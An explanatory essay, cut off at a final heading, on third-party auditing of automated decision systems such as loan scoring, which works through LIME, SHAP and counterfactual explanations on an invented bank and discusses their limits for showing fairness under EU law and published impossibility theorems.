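# Outside Oversight of Automated Decisions: The Expertise It Takes and the Limits of Explainable AI

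## Automated decisions, outside auditors and machine-made explanations

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that influences the decision. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort job applications, welfare offices to select claims for investigation, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The people who check whether the decisions are fair often come from outside the organisation, and include hired auditors, regulators, experts in lawsuits, researchers and journalists.

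Two claims about this outside checking affect how governments should write the rules for it: that the work demands very high expertise, and that explanations generated for a black-box model, one whose workings an observer cannot follow, are not enough to show that a decision was fair. If both are right, a law that requires companies to provide explanations and relies on generalist inspectors to review them will catch few unfair decisions.

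### Automated decisions and black boxes

Much of this software does not make the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive, which applies to federal departments, covers any system that assists or replaces human judgment at any point in an administrative decision, even if it only shows a score to the officer who makes the final decision. Software that estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction is in scope, and so is a tool that filters CVs before interviews. A program that rejects applicants under 18 is out of scope if the regulation itself sets that age, because the program then replaces nobody's judgment. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) uses a similarly wide definition and contrasts it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law,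 which reserves its higher standards for decisions that are solely automated. The wide definition is better suited to questions of fairness, because a biased score can lead a person to make an unfair decision.

The harm at issue is mostly discrimination based on legally protected characteristics, such as race or sex. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) gives the examples of a hiring tool that rejects women because it mimics the features of a mostly male workforce, and an advertising system that directs cashier jobs to women and taxi jobs to Black workers.

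A model can be a black box because its owner keeps it secret, because it is too complex to follow, or both. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* mentions an Australian applicant who could not find out how a system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to an outside supplier and was protected intellectual property. Publishing the rule might have solved that problem, but it would not make a complex model understandable. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) built a deliberately small neural network to predict law students' grades from three inputs, and even that network had 941 weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. An inherently interpretable model, by contrast, is simple enough for a person to read its rule directly.

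### Who does the checking

A third-party audit is an examination of a system against a stated standard by someone who neither built it nor uses it. In *Auditing algorithms* (2022), the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards can give advice but not assurance. They also noted that audits go out of date quickly, because firms retrain some models every week or even every day, and earlier test results may no longer hold.

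People in the field disagree about who counts as a third party. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a convention in which a company checking its own product is a first-party audit, a customer or the customer's contractor checking it is a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose is a third-party audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) is stricter. It counts any firm under contract to the developer as second-party, including the large accountancy firms, and keeps "third-party" for organisations with no such contract.

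The dispute is about money and control over publication. A hired auditor usually gets access because the client wants the audit, but the client also pays for it and may decide what the public reads. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicted reporting on the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which sells hiring software, as a case in which the auditor's work reached readers through the company.

Regulators can investigate a business without its consent. In Britain, according to the DRCF paper, the competition authority can require data and code from a business during an investigation, and the financial regulator can compel interviews, visit premises and commission a report from an outside specialist. Some regulators also supervise firms, which means their examiners inspect them routinely, without waiting for a complaint. Routine inspection takes staff, however, and Raji and colleagues, who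 surveyed audit systems in fields from nursing homes to toys, found that public inspections tend to follow a complaint or a risk indicator because agencies lack the capacity to inspect everyone.

A court expert works inside a lawsuit, for one of the parties or for the judge, and can inspect what the other side discloses voluntarily or under court order.

Researchers and journalists choose their own targets and publish what they like, but they rarely have any right to see inside a system, and those who scrape websites for data risk legal action. They rely on what they can observe from outside. In 2021, for example, the *Wall Street Journal* set up 100 automated accounts to watch TikTok videos and recorded what the app then recommended. Raji and colleagues credit such outsiders with some of the most striking findings of algorithmic bias, but note that their work is not conventionally called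 auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) makes the same distinction because it defines an audit as requiring formal access to the system and ending in a definite outcome, such as pass or fail.

### What an outsider may inspect

An invented lender shows how much depends on access. The bank scores each applicant by this rule:

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands of euros) − 3 if the applicant lives in district A

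The bank approves anyone who scores 6 or more. One applicant earns 40,000 euros and lives in district A. The applicant's score is 8 − 3 = 5, so the bank refuses the loan.

An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs to a model, called queries, and see the outputs. Here the auditor could enter the same income with each kind of address and see one application refused and the other approved. Further queries would locate the two thresholds, 45,000 euros in district A and 30,000 everywhere else. This is quick with two inputs, but real systems describe a person by dozens or hundreds, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Nobody can try all the combinations, so the auditor has to guess which ones to test.

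White-box access is permission to inspect the model's weights, architecture and internal activations (the intermediate values a network computes while producing its answer). At this bank, the auditor could read the −3 directly. In a large neural network, the auditor would find a mass of numbers that can't be interpreted without further analysis, which is one reason access and expertise are hard to discuss separately.

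Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. It could show an auditor why the bank put the district into the rule, which past loans the bank used to arrive at the figure of 3, and whether its own staff had objected, none of which could be learned from queries, however many the auditor ran.

The scheme comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which adds a grey-box category for partial views of a model's internals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) instead treats access as a continuous scale that runs from the final output to the raw score behind it, and then back through the network layer by layer. An auditor who sees "5" where the applicant sees only "refused" is already one step along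 that scale. Companies resist giving further access, citing trade secrecy and privacy. How much an auditor gains from each step depends on the task. In the simulations by Goyal and colleagues, extra data helped more than extra access for estimating a gap between groups.

### How the explanations work

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision that a separate method produces afterwards, without simplifying the model. The two main types are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its share in the decision, and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for computing feature attributions.

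**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour around a single case. The analyst makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, queries the model on each, gives more weight to the copies that lie closest to the original, and fits a short linear formula to the weighted answers. In symbols, the analyst looks for the formula g that minimises

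Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the model's answer for the altered copy z, π(z) is that copy's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the formula short. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

If the invented bank returns its scores, LIME recovers the rule exactly, +2 for each 10,000 euros of income and −3 for district A, because the rule is linear. If the bank returns only "approved" or "refused", the result depends on the range of incomes in the altered copies. When incomes run from 30,000 to just under 45,000 euros, the district alone determines the answer, so the fitted formula gives the district all the weight and income none. When the range is wider, the formula gives income some weight too. Both results are consistent with what Ribeiro and colleagues promised, which was only local faithfulness. They warned that an input can matter a great deal across the whole model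 and little near one case, or the reverse.

**SHAP**, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. Because the order can affect the size of these moves, it averages them over all possible orders.

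Suppose that the bank's applicants earn 40,000 euros on average, that half of them live in district A, and that income and district are unrelated. The average score is then 8 − 1.5 = 6.5. Revealing that the applicant earns 40,000 changes nothing, because that is the average. Revealing that the applicant lives in district A lowers the expected score from 6.5 to 5. Revealing the two facts in the opposite order gives the same amounts, so the SHAP values are 0 for income and −1.5 for district. Adding them to the average gives the applicant's score, 6.5 + 0 − 1.5 = 5. For a linear rule with unrelated inputs, each SHAP value can be calculated more quickly by multiplying the weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, which gives 2 × (4 − 4) = 0 for income and −3 × (1 − 0.5) = −1.5 for district.

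The zero means that this applicant's income is typical. It is easy to misread as a sign that income carries no weight in the rule, but another 5,000 euros of income would have secured the loan.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only one satisfies three conditions. The amounts must sum to the model's actual output, a missing input must receive zero, and an input's value must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more or just as much. LIME with its usual settings breaks the first condition, the third, or both. SHAP values are hard to compute because the number of combinations doubles with every added input, so practical versions estimate them, often by assuming that the inputs are unrelated. Suppose residents of district A earned 35,000 euros on average and everyone else 45,000, with people on 40,000 split evenly between district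 A and elsewhere. The full definition would then give this applicant +0.5 for income and −2 for district, while assuming unrelated inputs would still give 0 and −1.5.

Wachter and colleagues proposed explaining decisions with counterfactuals, which tell people what would have had to be different to change the outcome, such as "had your income been £45,000, you would have received the loan". A program finds a counterfactual by searching for the smallest change to the person's data that produces the desired result. To measure the size of a change, it divides the change in each input by that input's typical spread in the population, and it favours changing a few inputs over changing many slightly.

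Two counterfactuals are true for the refused applicant. With 5,000 euros more income the score would have been 6, and with an address in another district it would have been 8. To say which is closer, someone has to decide how many euros of income count as equal to a move across town. A refusal letter that mentioned only the income would be accurate but would leave out the district. This is the basis of the argument that the provider of an explanation can choose the one that suits it. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, partly because the closest one may concern something the person cannot change.

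In their test on the law students, they searched for the changes that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. At first the program produced impossible values for race, such as 0.3 or −0.4 for a variable that could only be 0 or 1. When they forced the variable to be either 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for Black students changed the student's race to white, which exposed a bias in the network. They point out that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that race affected the decision, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

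### Measuring fairness

The methods above deal with decisions about one person, but most legal and statistical tests of discrimination compare groups. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' average predictions or rates of favourable decisions. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a bank approves 60 of every 100 men and 45 of every 100 women, the gap is 15 percentage points and the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

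A proxy is an input that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are correlated. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the standard example of a postal code that stands in for race. District A could easily be a proxy. If most of its residents belonged to an ethnic minority, the bank's rule would disadvantage that minority without containing any information about ethnicity.

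Fairness has several competing definitions, and a system can satisfy one and fail another. One definition requires equal approval rates across groups, and another requires equal error rates. A third, from Matt Kusner and colleagues, requires that the decision stay the same in a counterfactual world where the person belongs to a different race or sex. The simplest check of this kind is to change the ethnicity on the form and run the model again. The invented bank would pass because its rule doesn't use ethnicity as an input, but it might still fail a comparison of approval rates. An auditor's report that a system is "fair" therefore tells readers little unless it states which definition was used.

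### The main positions

The most hopeful view of explanations goes back to Ribeiro and colleagues, who used LIME to show that a text classifier with 94% accuracy relied on meaningless words such as "Posting" and "Host", and found that people without expertise could use the explanations to pick the better of two models. Wachter and colleagues defend explanations more narrowly, as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it or do better next time; they expect large-scale statistics to work better for uncovering systematic bias. A second camp would accept only readable models where the stakes are high. Bordt and colleagues come close to this view, concluding that a society unwilling to leave any discretion to the owner of a black box has to forbid the black box and favour inherently interpretable or otherwise constrained models. Others think that testing outcomes is enough. Google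 argued this when it lobbied on the EU's AI Act in 2021, saying that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better argument for such testing, that queries reveal how the system actually behaves, but it defends black-box access only as the minimum an auditor should have. Casper and colleagues answer that a model can pass simple statistical tests and still reason in a biased way, and they want white-box and outside-the-box access wherever the scrutiny has to be serious. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for both access and auditors with deep expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance. Its recommendations are for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and auditing a bank's credit score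 may not need anything like that level of expertise or access.

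## What an explanation must do to show that a decision was fair

An auditor who calls a loan refusal fair is claiming to know what led to the decision, that the rule behind it is acceptable, and that the rule treats groups alike. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals address only what led to the decision. As the example of the invented bank shows, such an explanation can be completely true without establishing that the rule is acceptable or treats groups alike.

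The bank refuses an applicant from district A who earns 40,000 euros and scores five, one point short. The true explanation is that the applicant lost three points for living in district A and would have been approved with the same income at another address.

### Explanation and justification

That explanation gives no reason for the deduction. The bank may have found that residents of district A default more often than other people on the same income, or a manager may have picked the number years ago on a hunch. The applicant would get the same letter either way, although most people would judge the two deductions very differently.

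The explanation is no better as evidence of how the bank treats groups. Suppose 200 people apply, half of them from an ethnic minority. All earn 40,000 euros, and 100 live in district A. The bank approves the 100 who live elsewhere. If 50 members of each group live in district A, the bank approves half of each group and the impact ratio is 1. If 80 minority and 20 majority applicants live there, it approves 20 minority and 80 majority applicants, and the ratio falls to 0.25. A refused applicant gets the same explanation in both cases. The average score is 6.5 both times, so SHAP gives −1.5 to the district and 0 to income, and the counterfactuals are still 5,000 euros more or a different address. An auditor who has only this explanation can't tell whether the bank approves both groups at the same rate.

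Equal approval rates would not make the rule acceptable either. A bank that deducted three points from everyone with an odd house number would probably approve ethnic groups with similar incomes at similar rates, but it could not justify the deduction.

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish two complaints that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable when nobody can follow its rule, and non-intuitive when people can follow the rule but can't see why it makes sense. Explanation methods help with inscrutability. Selbst and Barocas argue that outsiders can't judge a non-intuitive rule without knowing why the developers built the model as they did, and that firms should therefore document those choices. At the invented bank, the useful document would record where the figure of three came from.

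Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer (2021) draw the line slightly differently in *Beyond Explainability*. They define an explanation as a description of the system that depends on nothing outside it, and a justification as an appeal to an outside norm, such as a law or the system's stated purpose. "The district cost you three points" is an explanation. "Credit law lets us count the district, and its residents default more often at the same income" is an attempt at justification, and the applicant could dispute either the legal claim or the claim about defaults. Bordt and colleagues find the same distinction in legal writing on the GDPR. They quote Mireille Hildebrandt, who holds that data protection law calls more for a justification of the decision-making than for an account of its heuristics.

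An explanation can still help someone seeking a justification, because nobody can ask a bank to defend a deduction they don't know about. In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues, consultants at Protiviti, trained a model on German loan records to predict which loans would go bad. For one applicant, the model put the probability of a bad loan at 82%, and LIME named a low checking account and a low age as the main reasons. An auditor would want to know that youth had counted against this person. But the LIME chart can't settle the legal question of whether a lender may count youth, or the statistical question of how young applicants fare overall.

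The chart is also no evidence that the model is any good. The model classified 148 of 200 test loans correctly. If the table of results is labelled correctly, a bank that called every loan good would have been right 165 times. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on diagnoses assigned at random. The first was right 96% of the time and the second 36%, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

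### The argument from conflicting interests

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are the wrong tool whenever the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want different things. They call a setting cooperative when the two sides' interests coincide. A company that makes software for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to understand it, and a developer hunting for bugs has no reason to hide them. A refused loan is an adversarial setting because the bank knows that the customer may use the explanation to argue discrimination, so it gains from giving one that nobody can contest.

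People want explanations so that they can trust a decision-maker, contest a decision or do better next time. An explanation serves those purposes only if it is true. When people deal with each other repeatedly, they have a reason to be truthful, because giving a false explanation makes others trust them less later. A bank has less of this reason with an applicant it refuses, who may deal with it only once.

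A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so honesty would not solve the problem. The model's data cover only part of the world. If a medical model has data on age and blood pressure but none on smoking, an explanation may attribute to age a disease that smoking caused. There is also no unique mathematical way to divide a decision among the inputs the model does have. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods measure different, sensible things and give different results.

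Bordt and colleagues demonstrated this on a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one individual, SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, ranked capital gains first. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual.

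The provider has a lot of freedom because it chooses the explanation method, the settings (such as how many altered copies LIME makes and how it weights them), and the model. On a set of diabetes records, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient.

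SHAP also needs a reference population, and the invented bank could choose one that hides the district's effect. Measured against all applicants, the SHAP values are −1.5 for the district and 0 for income. Suppose the bank instead compares the applicant with successful borrowers from the same district, who earn 50,000 euros on average. Their average score is 10 − 3 = 7, two points above the applicant's. Because everyone in the comparison lives in district A, SHAP assigns the whole −2 to income and nothing to the district. The bank could defend this as comparing like with like, and nothing in its explanation would be false. Bordt and colleagues produced the same kind of switch with a toy dataset of two population groups.

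To catch such moves by testing the explanations, an examiner has to be able to query the model, even just to check that an explanation belongs to the model in use. An examiner with that access can measure approval rates for different groups directly, using data of their own choosing, which makes the bank's explanations redundant. An examiner who also has the source code and the training data can check that the bank implemented its explanation method properly, but can't check that the resulting explanations are correct, because there are no correct explanations to compare them with. Bordt and colleagues advise examiners with either level of access to ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions. These tests may resemble an explanation method, as long as the examiner designs and runs them.

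### How far that argument goes

The argument is a sound reason not to accept a company's own explanations as proof of fairness. It holds even if the company never lies and only chooses among defensible explanations, because an outsider would have trouble objecting to any one choice.

Bordt and colleagues also call local post-hoc explanations "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial settings. This is too strong, because two explanations can describe different things and both be true. "The district put you 1.5 points below the average" and "another 5,000 euros would have secured the loan" are both true of the refused applicant. Bordt and colleagues anticipate this objection in a footnote, where they say the variety is their point. The variety is a good reason not to let the bank choose the explanation, but it does not make each explanation worthless. Anyone who can query the model can check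 a counterfactual by changing the income and running the model again.

The claim that explanations become redundant applies to an examiner who can query the model, but the applicant and many outsiders can't do that. *Addressing the regulatory gap* criticises the EU's AI Act for giving researchers and civil society groups no access to models or data. For applicants and these outsiders, the alternative to a selective explanation is often no information at all.

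A regulator could also limit this freedom by fixing the explanation method, its settings and the reference population in advance. Bordt and colleagues accept that good defaults exist for some settings and sanity checks can rule out unreasonable methods. A fixed reference population would stop the invented bank from hiding the district. However, the bank could still choose among models that predict about equally well but produce different explanations, and it is hard to see on what grounds a regulator would forbid one of them.

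The evidence is also limited, because the experiments use small public datasets and involve no company trying to hide anything. Bordt and colleagues took their examples from the first cases in each test set rather than searching for dramatic ones. They showed that a provider has room to choose, but not how often a provider could use that room to conceal a particular bias. They also say that more research is needed on which legal requirements an examiner can assess by querying a model directly.

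### Contesting a decision without proving it fair

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people contest or change a decision, which does not require proof of fairness. If the bank writes that an income of 45,000 euros would have been enough, and the applicant earns 46,000, the bank has the wrong figure on file. The applicant can have the refusal reversed without anyone asking whether the deduction for district A is fair.

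Recourse, the chance to do better next time, is less secure. An applicant who spends a year raising their income to 45,000 euros relies on the bank not to change its rule in the meantime. Using the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical individual from one model and found that fewer than half still worked on a second model that had reached the same decision. If a bank switched between two such models, most of its earlier advice would be useless unless the bank had promised to honour it.

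Explanations may also be more useful inside a company than outside it. Damen and colleagues ask whether a layer of explanations can help internal auditors check compliance with the AI Act, and conclude that it depends, because some methods oversimplify the model or give inconsistent results. They add that programming is not the core skill of most internal auditors, so a method that needs careful tuning may be too difficult for them. An internal auditor who wants to find faults and has management's support works in a nearly cooperative setting. The argument about conflicting interests is much weaker there, though it is strong again when the company shows the same explanations to a regulator.

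### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for replacing black boxes with inherently interpretable models. Rudin's reason is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the model, it would be equivalent to the model, and a bank could use it instead of the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and the people affected don't know which cases those are. An inherently interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read the actual rule it uses to make decisions.

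Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, readable models do not generally predict less well on data that come in tables with meaningful columns, as most data on loan applicants and defendants do. In one of Rudin's examples, a short list of if-then rules using age, sex and the number of prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. Rudin's general argument is that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Rudin concedes that finding it can take more computation and more knowledge of the field than training a black box. Using readable models therefore still requires expertise, but it moves some of the work from the auditor to the developer.

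Bordt and colleagues ran their experiments for another purpose, but the accuracy figures they report mostly support Rudin. On the German credit data, a black-box model of boosted decision trees was right 76% of the time and the much simpler logistic regression 74%. On the diabetes data, the random forest reached 74% and linear regression 71%. If a two-point gap held up in practice, a lender with 100,000 applicants would make 2,000 more mistakes with the simpler model, harming both the lender and the people it misjudges. On datasets this small, however, such a gap may be chance. Results from small tables are also a poor guide to images, speech or free text, where neural networks have the greatest advantage. Bordt and colleagues worry that a strict requirement would keep such networks out of healthcare and other important fields.

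They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate than post-hoc explanations, but they know of no research that tests this when a model's owner has something to hide. There is some reason to doubt it, because if many simple models perform equally well, a bank can choose the one whose inputs look most innocent.

A readable model is clearly better than any post-hoc method at showing what affected a decision, but readability alone doesn't show that the decision was fair. The invented bank's rule is about as readable as a rule can be, yet an auditor who reads the −3 still has to find out where the number came from and who lives in district A. Amsterdam faced this problem when it found bias in a welfare model it had built to be readable.

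### What European law requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation, mainly so that they can dispute the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2022, scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and Bordt and colleagues expected the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to decide.

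The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely did so. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated CK as not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Yet the information it supplied suggested that CK's credit standing was very good. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency then provided no further information, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went back to court.

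The judges in Vienna decided that only an expert could work out what information the agency had to give CK, so they appointed one. The expert said the agency should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's.

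The CJEU, by contrast, held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a concise, easily understood form, and it can't use the system's complexity as an excuse. Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this duty. For a credit profile, the Austrian court may find it sufficient for the agency to state how far different personal data would have changed the result. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats this suggestion, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

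This brings the problem of choice into the law, since a lender can decide which change to mention. The company must describe what it actually applied, which rules out an invented explanation, but a selective one might pass. CK's case also shows that an unwilling company's explanation can be useful. The agency's account did not fit the refusal, and the CJEU held that if the Vienna court confirms the discrepancy, the agency must explain it. A careful, incontestable explanation of the kind Bordt and colleagues describe would have been safer for Dun & Bradstreet.

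The agency had also argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK more. Under the judgment, a company that invokes a trade secret, or the privacy of other people, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A judge or an official may therefore have to examine the inner workings of a scoring system, and the Vienna judges needed an expert just to establish what an explanation should contain. The right covers only the person's own case, so the judgment does not entitle CK to learn how the agency's scores for women compare with its scores for men.

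The *EU AI Act* adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including credit scoring. As Damen and colleagues summarise them, Article 13 requires enough transparency for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to interpret its output, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and intervene. Both articles concern the companies that build and use the system, while Article 86 lets the person affected ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of the system's output, so it can apply where a human officer signed the refusal. It does not require the deployer to show that the decision was fair.

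Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, criticise the Act for setting no measurable standard of fairness and for using "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. Damen and colleagues go further and find no clear obligation to assess or correct bias. This seems wrong, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, refers to an existing duty on providers of high-risk systems to detect, prevent and correct biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. It also allows more companies to process sensitive personal data for this purpose, subject to strict safeguards. That permission may do more for fairness between groups than any right to an explanation, because a bank that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity can't compare approval rates by ethnicity.

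The same amendment postponed Articles 13 and 14 until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Article 86 was not postponed, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 appears to govern it and its right to an explanation should already exist, though it may have little effect yet. The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this exempts a bank's existing scoring model from Article 86 as well. An applicant whom that model turns down today would have to rely on the GDPR, which offers no such right where a loan officer did more than follow the score.

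## Mathematical limits on what explanations reveal

A duty to explain decisions does not guarantee that the recipient can learn much from the explanation, even when the company computes it honestly and exactly. Since 2019, several groups of computer scientists have proved theorems on this question, most of which show limits on what explanations can reveal. Most of the theorems concern the worst case, so how much they matter to a particular lender depends on the kind of model it uses and on what an auditor may ask of it.

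### One attribution, several rules

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output:

sum of attributions = f(x) − average of f

A method is linear if each input's attribution in a sum of two models equals the sum of its attributions in those two models. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the person's own.

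At the invented bank, the refused applicant from district A earned 40,000 euros, exactly the average, and the SHAP values were 0 for income and −1.5 for the district. Suppose a rival bank ignores income:

score = 8 − 3 if the applicant lives in district A

If half the rival bank's applicants live in district A, its average score is 6.5, as before. The applicant again scores 5, with SHAP values of 0 and −1.5. Yet the original bank would lend to this person if they earned another 5,000 euros, while the rival refuses everyone in district A, whatever they earn. The SHAP values don't show which bank produced them.

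This example depends on the applicant having an average income. For a resident of district A earning 50,000 euros, the SHAP value for income would be 2 × (5 − 4) = 2 at the original bank and 0 at the rival. A less rigid rule can remove that difference. Suppose incomes of 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 euros are equally common, and a bank with two income bands gives 5 points below 35,000 euros and 10 points above, before the usual deduction for district A. The average for income is then 8 points, the same as at the original bank, and the resident gets 10 points for income at either bank, so both banks report a SHAP value of 2 for income. If the resident's income fell to 40,000 euros, the original bank would refuse the loan with a score of 5, but the bank with two bands would still approve it with a score of 7.

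Bilodeau and colleagues proved that examples like this exist for every complete and linear method once the class of models is moderately rich, which neural networks easily are. The attributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, and a flexible model can offset almost any behaviour near the applicant with different behaviour elsewhere. In the worst case, a test that relies on the attributions alone does no better than random guessing at yes-or-no questions about the model's behaviour near one person, such as whether slightly more income would raise the score. The share of true cases the test detects and the share of false cases it correctly dismisses add up to no more than 100%, which tossing a coin also achieves. The result extends to identifying inputs the model should not be relying on, and to advising people how to get a better decision.

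The theorem does not apply to linear models. In these models, each feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average, so anyone who knows the averages can calculate the weights, except for features where the person's value is exactly average.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that once an auditor has defined the question, simply evaluating the model many times can work better than more complicated attribution methods. One query is enough to tell whether 5,000 euros more would secure the loan. Questions about a whole group of similar people take more queries. An auditor with a direct connection to the model can run these easily, but an applicant filling in a web form cannot. The auditor must also be able to turn a vague worry about unfairness into a question that can be tested on the model.

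### A SHAP value of zero for everyone

Analysts often average the size of an input's SHAP values over many people and discard the input if the average is small. An auditor might likewise conclude from a small average for ethnicity that the model ignores it. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that this reasoning is unsafe, because an input can have a SHAP value of exactly zero for every real person and still affect the output.

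The usual version of SHAP combines one person's inputs with other people's, so it evaluates the model on combinations that no real person has. The model's outputs for these imaginary people influence the explanations that real people receive. In an invented example of this effect, four ethnic groups live in four districts, and each group lives in only two of them. The lender has the same number of applicants from each of the eight combinations that occur. The table shows the points the model adds or deducts for each combination, with brackets around those that never occur.

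| | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | −1 | −1 | (+3) | (+3) |
| Group 2 | (−3) | +1 | +1 | (−3) |
| Group 3 | (+3) | (+3) | −1 | −1 |
| Group 4 | +1 | (−3) | (−3) | +1 |

Among real applicants, only the group affects the score. Members of groups 1 and 3 lose a point wherever they live, and members of groups 2 and 4 gain one. The average over all applicants is 0. For someone from group 1 in the North, revealing the group first moves the expected score from 0 to +1, the average of the whole top row, and revealing the district then moves it to −1. Revealing the district first changes nothing, because each column averages 0, and revealing the group then moves the score to −1. Averaged over the two orders, the SHAP value is 0 for the group and −1 for the district. The same calculation gives every real applicant 0 for the group and either −1 or +1 for the district.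 An auditor would conclude that this lender discriminates by address but not by ethnicity, when the reverse is true.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a simple fix, which is to shuffle each column of the data separately and compute the SHAP values on the shuffled table, where combinations missing from the real data also appear. In the invented case, the group's SHAP value is then +2 or −2 in every bracketed cell, which shows that the model depends on the group. They proved that a small average on shuffled data justifies discarding the input, and that this also holds for KernelSHAP, the approximation most people use. The fix takes little extra work, but it requires querying the model on the shuffled data, so an auditor can't apply it to charts the company has already produced. Even if the value for ethnicity were truly zero, the model could still be using a proxy for it.

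When inputs are correlated, even a simple ranking by importance cannot be faithful to the model, stable and complete (putting all the inputs in order) at once, according to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026). If two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on either, so a faithful ranking may reverse when the lender retrains its model. Averaging over many models gives a steadier ranking, but it serves someone contesting a refusal poorly, because it may not be faithful to the single model that produced the refusal.

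### When an explanation rules anything out

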